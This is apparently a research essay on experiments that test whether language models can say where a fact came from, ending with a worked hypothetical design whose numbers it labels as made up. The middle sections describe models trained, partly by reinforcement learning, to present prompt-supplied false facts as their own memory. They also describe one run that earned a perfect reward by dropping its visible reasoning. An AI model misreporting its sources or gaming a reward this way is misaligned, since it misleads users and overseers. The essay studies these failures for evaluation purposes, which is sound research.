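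A source experiment only requires the model to answer direct questions about the fact. Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning*, found this easier than getting models to use a fact. Their models often recalled a fact when asked but ignored it in tasks where it mattered. Some of the fine-tuned models did worse on standard tests of knowledge and instruction following, and a model that follows instructions badly may give bad source reports for that reason alone. Their document generator also kept reusing the same names, and "Sarah Chen" appeared in the data 439,000 times. If a fictional composer had that name, an exposure record could not rely on a name search to find the documents about her.

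### Playing along with a fact

Suppose a prompt states that Brenwick grew up in Tarsholm. One model accepts this as information, and another treats the prompt as the opening of a story. Asked where Brenwick grew up, both answer "Tarsholm". Asked how it knows, the first model may say the answer came from the prompt. The second might do the same, or it might stay in character and claim to have been Brenwick's neighbour. That claim would be false, but it would be poor evidence that the model can't keep track of its sources.

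These cases are hard to tell apart. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) gave Google's Gemini a system prompt stating that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini kept identifying itself as Qwen unless the researchers confronted it with strong evidence or used tricks close to a jailbreak. When they gave it an elaborate role, such as a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House, it almost always went back to identifying itself as Gemini after being told "You can stop roleplaying now". Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have a lasting effect either. Smith and colleagues think the plain Qwen prompt may have changed what Gemini believed about itself, though they regard such labels as uncertain.

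An experimenter could use their follow-up and tell the model to drop any role before asking for its source. The follow-up should go in a separate copy of the conversation, because it also suggests to the model that it had been playing a role.

Slocum and colleagues found a similar difference in training. They fine-tuned a model on conversations that repeated a false fact, under a system prompt stating that the fact was false and that the model must pretend otherwise. Without that prompt, the model no longer showed any belief in the fact. Labelling the training documents as false had much less effect, weakening belief only in the most absurd facts. The researchers put a notice at the top of every document stating that someone had inserted it "to make them believe something false", and in another version they also listed the false parts.

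When Slocum and colleagues showed models the labelled documents and asked whether to trust them, the models easily spotted the notice. But in training, the models learned the fact as if the notice weren't there, much as a person might remember a rumour but forget the warning that came with it. The result also fits Khalifa and colleagues' finding that putting a document's identifier only once, at the beginning, worked poorly. Nobody asked Slocum and colleagues' models whether they remembered the notice, so they may have retained it without using it. A source experiment could ask models whether the text that taught them the fact carried a warning.

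Slocum and colleagues asked some models what they had recently been fine-tuned on. Models trained only on synthetic documents sometimes named the right subject. They did so about as often when the question described the information as true as when it described it as false, so Slocum and colleagues attribute the answers to the subject being unusually prominent in the model after such narrow training. Mixing in web pages and starting each synthetic document with a special marker almost eliminated the correct answers, while only slightly reducing the models' belief in the synthetic information. A model that names the right subject may therefore only be naming the most prominent one, which is a much weaker ability than reporting where a particular answer came from.

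### One model for thousands of facts

Synthetic document fine-tuning needs a new training run for every set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger tried to replace these runs with a single one. They generated about 10,000 false facts and a set of documents for each. Every training example had a system prompt with one fact inside a tag, followed by a document written as if that fact were true. They scored the model only on how well it predicted the document. Across thousands of facts, the model could learn a general habit of treating whatever was in the tag as true in its writing.

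They also included some true facts, so that the model wouldn't learn to associate the tag with falsehood. They added ordinary requests where the tag was missing, empty or irrelevant. Then they put new facts in the tag and asked the model questions in an ordinary chat.

In one test, the tag stated that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. When a user asked how old Apple was, the trained Qwen3-8B began its reasoning with "I remember that Apple was founded in 1995", even though the date came from the tag, and concluded that the company was 28 years old. A language model judged whether each reply followed the false fact and whether it credited the tag or prompt, including in the chain of thought. When Qwen3-8B followed a false fact, it nearly always named the prompt as the source before training, but did so much less often afterward.

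Sutradhar and Roger define the belief rate as the share of replies that act on a fact from the prompt without mentioning its source. On simple questions about new facts, it rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. Elsewhere they report lower rates for replies that don't cite the prompt, about 0.54 with 100 facts and 0.76 with 4,000, so the higher figures may include some replies that do cite it. Adding more documents about each fact had less effect. In a smaller experiment with 40 facts, going from one document per fact to 500 raised the rate only from 0.21 to 0.32.

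Comparing the original and trained models can test a method of scoring source reports. Both models can get the same answer from the same prompt, but the trained model presents it as its own knowledge. A good scoring method should therefore rate the trained model's source reports as less accurate. If it doesn't, it probably can't detect misreporting in other models either.

This depends on the trained model still needing the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger checked this by testing the model without the tag, in effect a removal test. At the learning rate they chose, it accepted false facts no more often than the original model did. At higher learning rates, it accepted them even without the tag. So did a model trained on the documents without the ordinary requests, which accepted the false version 56% of the time when the tag was missing, so its prompt could no longer count as the only possible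 source.

### Belief and citation in one score

The belief rate combines whether a model accepts a fact with whether it credits the prompt as the source. A source experiment has to measure these separately, since a person can be completely convinced of something and still remember who told them. Under Sutradhar and Roger's measure, a model fails if it rejects the fact, but also if it accepts the fact and correctly credits the prompt.

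The combined score can hide a large difference between models. When Sutradhar and Roger trained the larger Qwen3.6-27B on 1,000 or 4,000 false facts, it followed them about 90% of the time, but at most 20% of its replies did so without citing the prompt. They describe most of this as the model following the tag rather than believing the facts. They may be right, but the model also reported its source accurately in large part. The training that made an 8-billion-parameter model hide its use of the prompt mostly failed to do so in this larger one.

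They also never asked any model where it had learned something, and counted only what the models said without being asked. A reply that simply gives Apple's age leaves out the source, as people often do without misleading anyone. "I remember that Apple was founded in 1995" falsely reports memory as the source. An experiment should count omissions and false reports separately. It should also ask about the source directly, since a model that rarely mentions the prompt on its own might still name it when asked.

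Even volunteered citations can be hard to grade. In one example, the tag stated that Mark Zuckerberg invented Python in 2015, and the user asked a question "based on this account". The model's reasoning used the date "as per the given account". The judge decided that the reply didn't cite the prompt. The model may only have been repeating the user's wording, but a stricter judge could have counted that phrase as a citation.

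The models also invented details. When the tag contained a fact about Tom Hanks retiring to run a pottery business in Maine, the model added that the studio was called "Hanks Pottery" and was in Waldoboro. Neither the name nor the town was in the prompt, so it would be wrong to give the prompt as their source. The source question therefore has to be about a specific claim, because one reply can contain claims from different sources.

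### Rewarding replies that hide the prompt

Sutradhar and Roger next used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce more of the replies that earn a reward. The model received a reward of 1 if it acted as if the tagged fact were true without mentioning the tag or system prompt anywhere, including in its reasoning, and 0 otherwise. After this training, the model cited its source even less often, including on new facts and different kinds of questions. Its behavior also depended less on the format of the fact. Before the training, replacing the sentence in the tag with a news article or a policy document lowered Qwen3-8B's rate of belief without citation from 0.77 to about 0.4. Afterward, the rate was at least 0.69 in every format.

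Some failed attempts show how a model can satisfy such a reward. An early version gave partial credit for indirect references to the prompt. The model then followed the facts 95% of the time, but on direct questions, 78% to 93% of the replies that followed the facts cited the prompt. In another run, with a higher learning rate, the model scored a perfect 1.0 because it almost stopped writing out its reasoning, where it could have mentioned the prompt. A search of that model's chain of thought would find no source reports, even if the model could have reported its sources when asked.

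The reward can't distinguish a model that has lost track of the source from one that has learned not to mention it. Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that their reward may have taught the model not to mention the source without changing what it believes. The misreport can be scored in both cases, but its explanation differs. Asking the model directly for the source would help, though the reward may also have taught it to avoid the subject when asked. The cache edits that Afendulev and colleagues used on untrained models might also help, by showing whether the trained model still has a trace of the source that could produce the correct report.

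Sutradhar and Roger examined the model's activations for signs that it represented a fact as false. They used the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words an activation is pushing the model towards, and counted words such as "false" and "mistaken" among the top ten. Just after a false fact in the tag, the original model averaged 0.534 such words. The model trained on documents averaged 0.013, about the same as for a true fact. This is some evidence that the trained model doesn't represent the fact as false. It doesn't show whether the model tracks where the fact came from, because the count would be just as low in a model that represented the fact as true and as coming from the prompt.

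The trained model still often abandoned the false fact when a user disputed it. After a user told it twice that it was wrong, it maintained the fact in 47% of conversations, or 55% after the reward training, compared with 0.6% for the original model.

### Novelty as a clue to the source

The training worked less well on facts dated after the model's original training data ended. On every kind of task, both trained models fell short of models fine-tuned on the individual facts, because they tended to attribute these facts to the prompt. The reward for not citing the prompt didn't remove the difference. Sutradhar and Roger explain that the model has no earlier knowledge of the events, so it attributes them to the context. The Tom Hanks fact, dated February 2026, is an exception, because the model still reported remembering it.

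If their explanation is right, the model was attributing any unfamiliar fact to the prompt, a shortcut that invented entities also allow. The dates could also be responsible, since a model that can estimate when its training data ends could rule out that data as the source of anything from "March 2026". An experimenter could separate the two explanations by using undated facts about equally unfamiliar people.

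A test built on invented facts can be improved by adding some false claims about familiar things, such as Apple's founding, because they make unfamiliarity a less useful clue to a claim's source. As with any counterfactual document, the experimenter has to keep only the replies that follow the prompt.

A model may also recognise that something is invented without using that knowledge when it answers. *Shared Imagination* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tested 13 models on multiple-choice questions about concepts that language models had made up. When asked directly whether a paragraph described a real concept, the models often recognised that it didn't. They were much less likely to choose an answer option stating that the concept didn't exist. These are old models, but the gap suggests that the wording of a source question could affect whether a model uses novelty as a clue. For example,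 "Had you heard of Brenwick before this conversation?" draws attention to whether Brenwick is new to the model.

### Losing the line between real and invented

Fine-tuning can also damage a model's ability to recognise novelty. Sutradhar and Roger gave models the question "Is e real or fictional?", with a name in place of *e*, and began the answer with "It is". They then compared the probabilities of the two possible next words:

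$$
p(e) = \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{real}) + P(\text{fictional})}
$$

The separation is the average $p(e)$ for 24 real names minus the average for 24 invented ones of the same types. It is 1 if the model distinguishes them perfectly and 0 if it can't distinguish them at all. The invented names included the composer Ivo Petranek and the town of Harrowdeen, which could easily have come from the same story as Brenwick and Tarsholm.

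| | Average for real names | Average for invented names | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Fine-tuned on one false fact (average of 25 models) | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
| Trained on many facts with the tag | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

Nearly all the loss came from accepting invented names. The models fine-tuned on a single fact hadn't trained on Petranek or Harrowdeen, but they gave such names about a one in three chance of being real. Separation for well-known fiction such as Hogwarts fell only from 0.992 to 0.925. Training on thousands of documents that present something false as fact may teach a model that a name it doesn't recognise could still belong to something real.

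Training with the tag lowered the score less. In that training, the model wrote false documents only when the tag contained a false fact, and the training also included true facts and ordinary requests. Any of these differences could explain the better score.

Sutradhar and Roger didn't test whether the damage carries over to source reports, but it easily could. Suppose an experimenter fine-tunes one copy of a model on Brenwick's home town and gives an untouched copy the same fact in its prompt. The fine-tuned copy might report "I learned this in training" because of what it learned from the documents, or because fine-tuning made it more likely to treat any unfamiliar name as known. If the untouched copy correctly names the prompt as its source, that could be partly because it still treats Brenwick's name as unfamiliar. The two copies would then differ in how they treat unfamiliar names in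 general, as well as in their exposure to the fact about Brenwick.

As with the blind test for *FictionalQA*, it would be fairer to fine-tune both copies on documents about invented people and leave Brenwick out of only one set. If the copy trained on Brenwick also claims to remember Ivo Petranek, whom neither copy has read about, its correct report about Brenwick is very weak evidence that it can identify its sources.

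## A combined experiment covering every route, worked through with numbers

Each design so far covers one or two exposure routes, with its own models, facts and questions. If a model reports its sources correctly 95% of the time in one experiment and 60% of the time in another, nobody can tell whether the route made the difference. Seven of the designs compare as follows:

| Design | Exposure route | What the researchers invented | Control for prior knowledge | Control for leakage | What the label certifies |
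|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchenbauer and colleagues | Stated in training | Events, with their people and places | GPT-4o attempts each question without the document | No training on a third of the events | Training included documents about the event |
| Krasheninnikov and colleagues | Stated in training, in a known order | Names for real people | Random strings as names | Random assignment of people to stages | The stage in which the model trained on a person |
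| Afendulev and colleagues | Stated in the prompt | Only the false documents | Each model first answers with filler text in place of the document | Documents of equal length, some of them irrelevant | Whether the document contained the answer |
| Zhou and colleagues | Suggested in the prompt | Nothing | Four answers without the suggestion | The same four answers | Whether the answer usually depends on the suggestion |
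| Balesni and colleagues | Implied by premises in separate training documents | Couples and birthplaces | Comparison with shuffled answers | Fixed templates that never state the conclusion | The model combined the premises, if it answers reliably |
| Treutlein and colleagues | Implied by many training examples | Code names for real cities | Different code numbers for each copy of the model | Distances with random errors, and only to faraway cities | No text stated the answer |
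| Sutradhar and Roger | Stated in the prompt, to a model trained to treat it as knowledge | False facts | Test without the fact in the prompt | New facts that the training didn't include | The fact came from the prompt |

An experimenter could instead send the same invented facts through every route. The experiment below is an illustration, and all its results are made up.

### Six hundred bridges

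The experiment uses 600 chains, each made up of a bridge, its designer and the designer's birthplace. In one chain, the premises are that Marta Oskell designed the Vellin Bridge and that Oskell was born in Drennock. The conclusion is that the designer of the Vellin Bridge was born in Drennock. The question for this chain is always "Where was the designer of the Vellin Bridge born?", so the model can't infer the correct source report from the wording.

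A program draws the names at random. There are 100 invented towns, and each is the birthplace in six chains. The experimenter divides the chains into six groups of 100, with every town appearing once in each group. A model that has learned only the list of towns will then be right 1% of the time in every group.

The groups go through these six conditions:

| Condition | Training documents | Document in the prompt | Correct source report |
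|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion in training | State the conclusion | Irrelevant | "I remember reading it" |
| Conclusion in the prompt | Nothing relevant | States the conclusion | "The document states it" |
| Premises in training | State one premise each | Irrelevant | "I combined facts I remember" |
| Premises in the prompt | Nothing relevant | States both premises | "I combined facts from the document" |
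| Conclusion in both | State the conclusion | States the conclusion | Needs a removal test |
| Nothing shown | Nothing relevant | Irrelevant | "I guessed" |

Documents that state the conclusion refer to "the designer of the Vellin Bridge" without naming Oskell, so they don't also supply the premises. When the premises are in the prompt, the document also describes a second bridge, with a designer from another town, so that the model can't simply name the only town mentioned.

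Each fact that belongs in training appears in 50 differently worded documents. One run has 400 such facts, because each chain with its premises in training needs two of them, so the experimenter generates 20,000 documents. The experimenter shuffles these together so that no condition's documents come later in training than another's. Background documents also mention every bridge and designer in unrelated contexts, such as toll prices, so that all the names appear equally often. Without these background documents, a model could use an unfamiliar name as a sign that its answer came from the prompt.

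A single fine-tuning run would leave each chain in one condition, so the experimenter does six runs, each starting from the same original model, and moves every group to the next condition each time. The Vellin Bridge's conclusion might be in training in the first run and in the prompt in the second. After six runs, every chain has gone through every condition, and each condition has 600 questions. If some bridges have especially memorable names, they help all the conditions equally.

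### Why a random draw assigns the chains

Research on membership inference, which tries to detect whether a text was in a model's training data, suggests that it matters which hundred chains the model trains on, even though the same program invented them all.

Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, describes the usual mistake, which is to choose the two sets of texts after the fact by guessing what a model was trained on. The sets then differ in date, source, style or length, and a detector can score well by detecting those differences alone. In one test, Nik Khah kept the same twelve famous lines from a model's training data and changed only the comparison sentences. The detector rated a sentence as more likely to be training data the more easily the model could predict it. Its AUC was 0.83 when the comparison sentences were the same lines with a word or so changed,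 and 0.94 when they were newly written modern prose. Twelve lines give only a rough estimate, but the model's exposure to those lines was the same in both comparisons.

An experimenter who made the never-shown chains by editing the trained ones would risk mistaking the effect of better wording for memory. Nik Khah tested models on less famous sentences from six novels, pairing each with a version that had one word changed. Models found the original easier to predict in at least 92% of pairs, but the size of the difference was about the same whether the training data contained the original once or a hundred times. The models were apparently responding to the novelist's better choice of word rather than remembering the sentence.

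Careful matching lowers detectors' scores. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) matched training texts to unseen texts by vocabulary, and by date and quality where they could. A classifier that saw only word counts and had no access to the model then did no better than chance at telling the two sets apart. On these matched texts, the best of 18 detectors had an average AUC of 0.68. When the researchers kept the unseen texts but replaced the matched training texts with random ones, the AUC of individual detectors changed by up to 0.42. On one set of mathematical web pages, the mismatch raised one detector's AUC by 0.29 and lowered another's by 0.31. A bad match can therefore hide a real effect as well as create a false one.

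In simulations, *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) likewise found that detection looked easier when the unseen examples came from a different distribution. The problem largely disappears when the tester controls what goes into the training data, according to *Shift-aware score transport for privacy auditing without retraining* (2026), and an experimenter who invents the facts has that control.

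In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) used it on real documents. They formed 7,814 pairs, nearly all matched for source, length and difficulty, and flipped a coin to decide which document in each pair to insert into the training of OLMo 2 1B. They compared the result with the developers' training run, which used the same data in the same order apart from the insertions. With the pairs matched this way, detectors that used only the trained model stayed within 0.07 of chance.

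In one set of pairs, the inserted paper's text came from its LaTeX source and the other paper's text came from a PDF. A model that had trained on neither could tell them apart with an AUC of 0.84. When the researchers rescored both papers in the same format, that advantage disappeared. The equivalent mistake with the bridges would be to have one language model write the training documents and another write the prompts.

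Scientific papers left out of training also became about 4% more probable per token, apparently because the model had trained on similar papers. Papers that were inserted gained only about another 2%. A test that compared 13 of the left-out papers with forum posts misclassified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. This is another reason to give every run its own never-shown chains instead of relying on a blind test of the original model.

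The rotation cancels differences between chains once all six runs are complete, but a model could still exploit a pattern within one run. If most of the railway bridges happened to have their conclusions in the training data, it could learn to reply "I remember" to any question about a railway. A random draw makes such a pattern unlikely.

### Searching the training documents

Before each run, the experimenter has to check that no training document reveals a conclusion it shouldn't. If only the premises belong in training, the experimenter first searches the text for documents that contain both "Vellin" and "Drennock". If nothing relevant belongs there, the search also covers documents that pair "Vellin" with "Oskell" or "Oskell" with "Drennock".

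A search can miss text that is in the data, so Nik Khah began every batch of searches with a sentence known to be there and discarded the batch if the search didn't find it. The searches showed that two of the twelve edited famous lines were variants people had really written.

Text search can also miss paraphrases, as it can with the facts about Brenwick. Banaei and colleagues searched 8.3 terabytes of training data for overlaps of at least 40 words and removed 156 documents from their candidates, but they acknowledge that reworded copies may remain. With the bridges, a document might reveal a conclusion without using either name.

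The experimenter can therefore have a language model read every document and flag any that state or imply a conclusion. To test this reviewer, they could plant 50 documents with disguised conclusions. If the reviewer finds 45 of these, it is catching about 90% of leaks. If it also flags 27 genuine leaks, there were probably about 30 genuine leaks, so about three remain. This estimate is reliable only if the planted leaks are as hard to spot as the genuine ones.

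### Correcting for lucky answers

Suppose the experimenter uses multiple-choice questions with four options, so guessing would get 25% right. The model answers 60% correctly when the conclusion was in training and 35% when it was shown nothing. The 10 points above chance in the second case could come from general patterns in the documents, which is how models in *FictionalQA* improved on questions about events they had never read about.

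Some of the 60% must also be lucky. If the model knows a share $k$ of the trained conclusions and guesses the rest with success rate $g$, its share of correct answers is $p = k + (1-k)g$. Rearranging gives

$$
k = \frac{p-g}{1-g} = \frac{0.60-0.35}{1-0.35} \approx 0.38
$$

Out of 100 trained chains, the model gets the conclusion right for 60, roughly 38 from knowledge and 22 by guessing. About 36% of its correct answers are therefore lucky guesses.

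This affects how source reports are scored. If the answer key is based on the exposure record, the correct report for all 60 is "I remember reading it". A perfectly honest model would give that report for the 38 it knew and say "I guessed" for the other 22, so it would score about 63%. A model that always claimed to remember would score 100%.

Open-ended questions nearly eliminate lucky guesses. If the model still gets 60% right but has only a 1% chance of guessing a town, under 1% of its correct answers are lucky. Open-ended questions are harder, so 60% may be optimistic. If the model could produce only the 38% it knew in the multiple-choice test, about 1.6% of its correct answers would be lucky, which is few enough to ignore.

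The formula assumes that the model either knows an answer or guesses it. But a model might remember enough to rule out two of the four towns. It would then get half of those questions right without knowing any of the answers, and the formula would count some of that partial memory as knowledge. The formula also assumes that the model guesses as often and as accurately about trained chains it doesn't know as about never-shown ones. If it replies "I don't know" more often about the never-shown chains, the estimate of $g$ will be too low.

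For the *FictionalQA* event split, where the model scored 45.3% on trained events and 43.4% on the others, the formula puts the share of known answers at about 3%. Such a test would leave almost no remembered answers to ask about. The correction also can't identify which individual answers were lucky. Banaei and colleagues ran into a similar limit. Thirteen matched pairs were enough to detect training on a collection of documents 80% of the time. But when they tested single documents, using one threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of unseen documents, they detected only 3.8% of those the model had trained on.

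### When the conclusion is in training and in the prompt

In this condition, more than one source could have produced the answer on its own, so the experimenter leaves these answers out of the main score and asks the model "Would you have given this answer without the document?" instead of asking for the source.

To find the correct reply, the experimenter replaces the document with an irrelevant one of the same length, asks for the birthplace four more times and applies the same thresholds as Zhou and colleagues. Asking only once may work almost as well. In their experiment, one extra answer reproduced the labels from four with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97, though that figure is biased upward because the extra answer was one of the four.

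Suppose the model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly with both sources. The removal test finds that 35 of those answers depended on the document and 57 didn't, and leaves three unscored. The correct reply is "no" for the 35 and "yes" for the 57. If the model replies "no" for 33 of the 35 but also for 40 of the 57, its balanced accuracy is

$$
\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{33}{35}+\frac{17}{57}\right) \approx 0.62
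$$

The model nearly always names the document as its source when it needed the document to answer, but it also does so for most of the questions it could have answered without it.

Across runs, the rotation places the same chain's conclusion in both training and the prompt, only in training, only in the prompt, or in neither. Mueller's advice calls for these four combinations, and a removal test can't produce them all. But each combination comes from a different fine-tuned copy.

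### Asking for the source

Each question gets a fresh conversation containing the document, the question about the birthplace, the model's answer and finally the source question. In a shared conversation, the reply about the Vellin Bridge could depend on what the model had just said about twenty other bridges. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* shows that feedback earlier in a long conversation can make source attribution less accurate. After a delay, the models correctly attributed 79.1% of the outside words they had copied correctly, but only 53.4% if they had been told along the way whether their replies were right.

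Conditions without a relevant document get an irrelevant one. Half of these irrelevant documents are timetables that list twenty towns, including the right one, like the ferry timetable with Tarsholm in it. A model that guesses from the timetable will be right 5% of the time, compared with 1% when it guesses without one. The never-shown chains get timetables equally often, and the experimenter corrects for lucky guesses separately for cases with and without a timetable.

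For the source question, the model can choose any of the five reports in the table of conditions or "I don't know where it came from", which the experimenter should count separately. "I guessed" has to be an option because it is the correct report when the model was shown nothing. The model can also decline to give a birthplace if it doesn't know it, and then there is no source to ask about.

The instructions should tell the model that it is acceptable to report having guessed. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, the prompts told models that it was normal to find an input irrelevant, and to expect their answer to stay the same if the missing input would have added nothing. Without the second reassurance, the median share of answers that the models predicted would change rose from 10.3% to 32.0% on one dataset. Because one sentence in the instructions can evidently have a large effect on self-reports,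 the experimenter should use identical instructions in every condition, then repeat part of the experiment with different wording.

The options also need to appear in random order. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* alternated the order of "external" and "internal" in its source question. Listing "internal" first raised by 40% the odds that a model would miscopy the word it had been given, even though copying the word did not depend on the order of the options.

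### Two baselines

A good score means little if a much simpler method could match it. The first baseline is a rule that searches the prompt for the town the model gave as its answer. If the rule finds the town, it reports the document as the source. Otherwise, it reports memory.

Suppose we score only whether the source was the document or training, and the model answers every question correctly. The rule is right whenever the conclusion or the premises are in the prompt. When they are in training, it is right half the time, because half the irrelevant documents are timetables that contain the right town. Its balanced accuracy is therefore 0.75. If no irrelevant document contained the right town, it would be 1.0.

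Zhou and colleagues' results show how much such a rule's score depends on the mix of questions. When the suggestion was correct, their matching rule scored 0.53 to 0.58 for the two Qwen models, which often answered correctly without it. The same models scored 0.72 to 0.83 after training. The rule scored 0.77 to 0.81 for a DeepSeek model that seldom answered correctly without the suggestion. Models have no knowledge of an invented fact unless the experiment supplies it, so experiments with invented facts need this baseline even more.

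The second baseline is another model that predicts the correct source report from the transcript alone. It comes from research on whether models can predict their own behaviour. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 70B to predict features of its own replies, such as whether a number would be even. They then trained GPT-4o to predict these features of Llama's replies, using the same kind of examples. Llama's predictions were 17 percentage points more accurate, which suggests that it had information about itself that wasn't in those examples.

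Beating a second model is a demanding test because much of what models report about themselves is also true of other models. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models how they would behave in situations described only in general terms. Their direct answers were almost uncorrelated with what they did. Indirect questions worked slightly better, but their predictive power seemed to come from information about AI assistants in general.

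In the bridge experiment, the second model would practise on labelled transcripts about half of the chains, then predict the labels for the other half. It shouldn't practise on the chains it will be tested on, because after seeing a chain in five conditions, it could work out the sixth by elimination.

*Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) runs the same test on a "blind" model trained on entirely different data and counts only how far the audited model's score exceeds the blind model's. The experimenter could add a similar check here by showing the original model the fine-tuned copy's transcripts as its own answers, then asking for the source. The original model never trained on the chains, so it could be right only by luck or by using clues in the transcript.

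The baselines would do very differently on different comparisons. These are the balanced accuracies to expect if the model answers directly, without writing out its reasoning:

| Comparison | Searching the prompt | Second model reading the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Training or prompt | 0.75 | Nearly 1.0 |
| Conclusion or premises in the prompt | 0.5 | Nearly 1.0 |
| Conclusion or premises in training | 0.5 | About 0.5 |
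| Conclusion in training or nothing shown | About 0.5 | About 0.5 |

The second model does well on the first two comparisons because it can read the document. Even a model that reports its source perfectly in these comparisons does only what an outside reader could do. In the last two comparisons, both conditions have irrelevant documents and the same kind of question and answer, so the transcript contains almost no clue to the source. If the fine-tuned model does better than chance on these, it must be using something it retained from training.

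That something might only be familiarity. As a simple baseline for their trained models' reports, Zhou and colleagues asked the untrained model whether it knew the answer and used the probability of "yes". On their two larger sets of questions, this baseline did 0.11 to 0.17 worse than the reports. The experimenter could ask about the bridges in the same way. If "Do you know where the designer of the Vellin Bridge was born?" separates trained chains from never-shown ones as well as the source report does, the report may only reflect confidence. Confidence would be a weaker explanation if the reports also separated remembered conclusions from combined ones among answers the model was equally confident about.

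### How many answers are enough

If 80% of source reports are correct in a sample of $n$ answers, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$
1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{n}}
$$

The margin of error is about 8 percentage points with 100 scored answers. Each run has 100 questions per condition, but in conditions where the model was shown the fact or its premises, only correct answers are scored. If the model gets 60 right, the margin grows to 10 points. Six runs at that rate would give 360 correct answers and reduce the margin to about 4 points.

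The estimate of how many conclusions the model knows is less precise because it combines two uncertain scores. With 100 multiple-choice questions in each condition, the 38% estimate has a margin of error of about 17 points, so the true share could easily be 25% or 50%. With six runs, the margin falls to about 7 points.

The intervals in Zhou and colleagues' experiment shrink at a similar rate. For Qwen3-8B after training, balanced accuracy on answers that matched the user's suggestion had a 95% interval of 0.69 to 0.84 with 106 answers, 0.76 to 0.83 with 548, and 0.72 to 0.76 with 1,908. The questions differed between the three sets of answers, so the intervals don't estimate exactly the same score.

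Suppose that in one run the model gets 60 answers right when the conclusion was in its training data and 40 right when only the premises were. Forty is generous, since models often can't combine premises they learned separately without writing out the steps. The model correctly reports "I remember reading it" for 48 of the 60 (80%), but correctly reports "I combined facts I remember" for only 12 of the 40 (30%). It claims to have read the conclusion for the other 28, so the 80% mostly reflects a habit of claiming to have read things. Its balanced accuracy is 55%, with a margin of error of about 9 points, so one run isn't enough to distinguish it from chance.

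If all six runs gave the same result, the margin would shrink to just under 4 points, and 55% would be distinguishable from chance. That calculation treats every answer as independent, but the answers within a run come from the same fine-tuned model, so the experimenter should also look at each run separately. If the models couldn't tell the two conditions apart, each run would have about an even chance of scoring above 50%, and all six would do so about 1.6% of the time.
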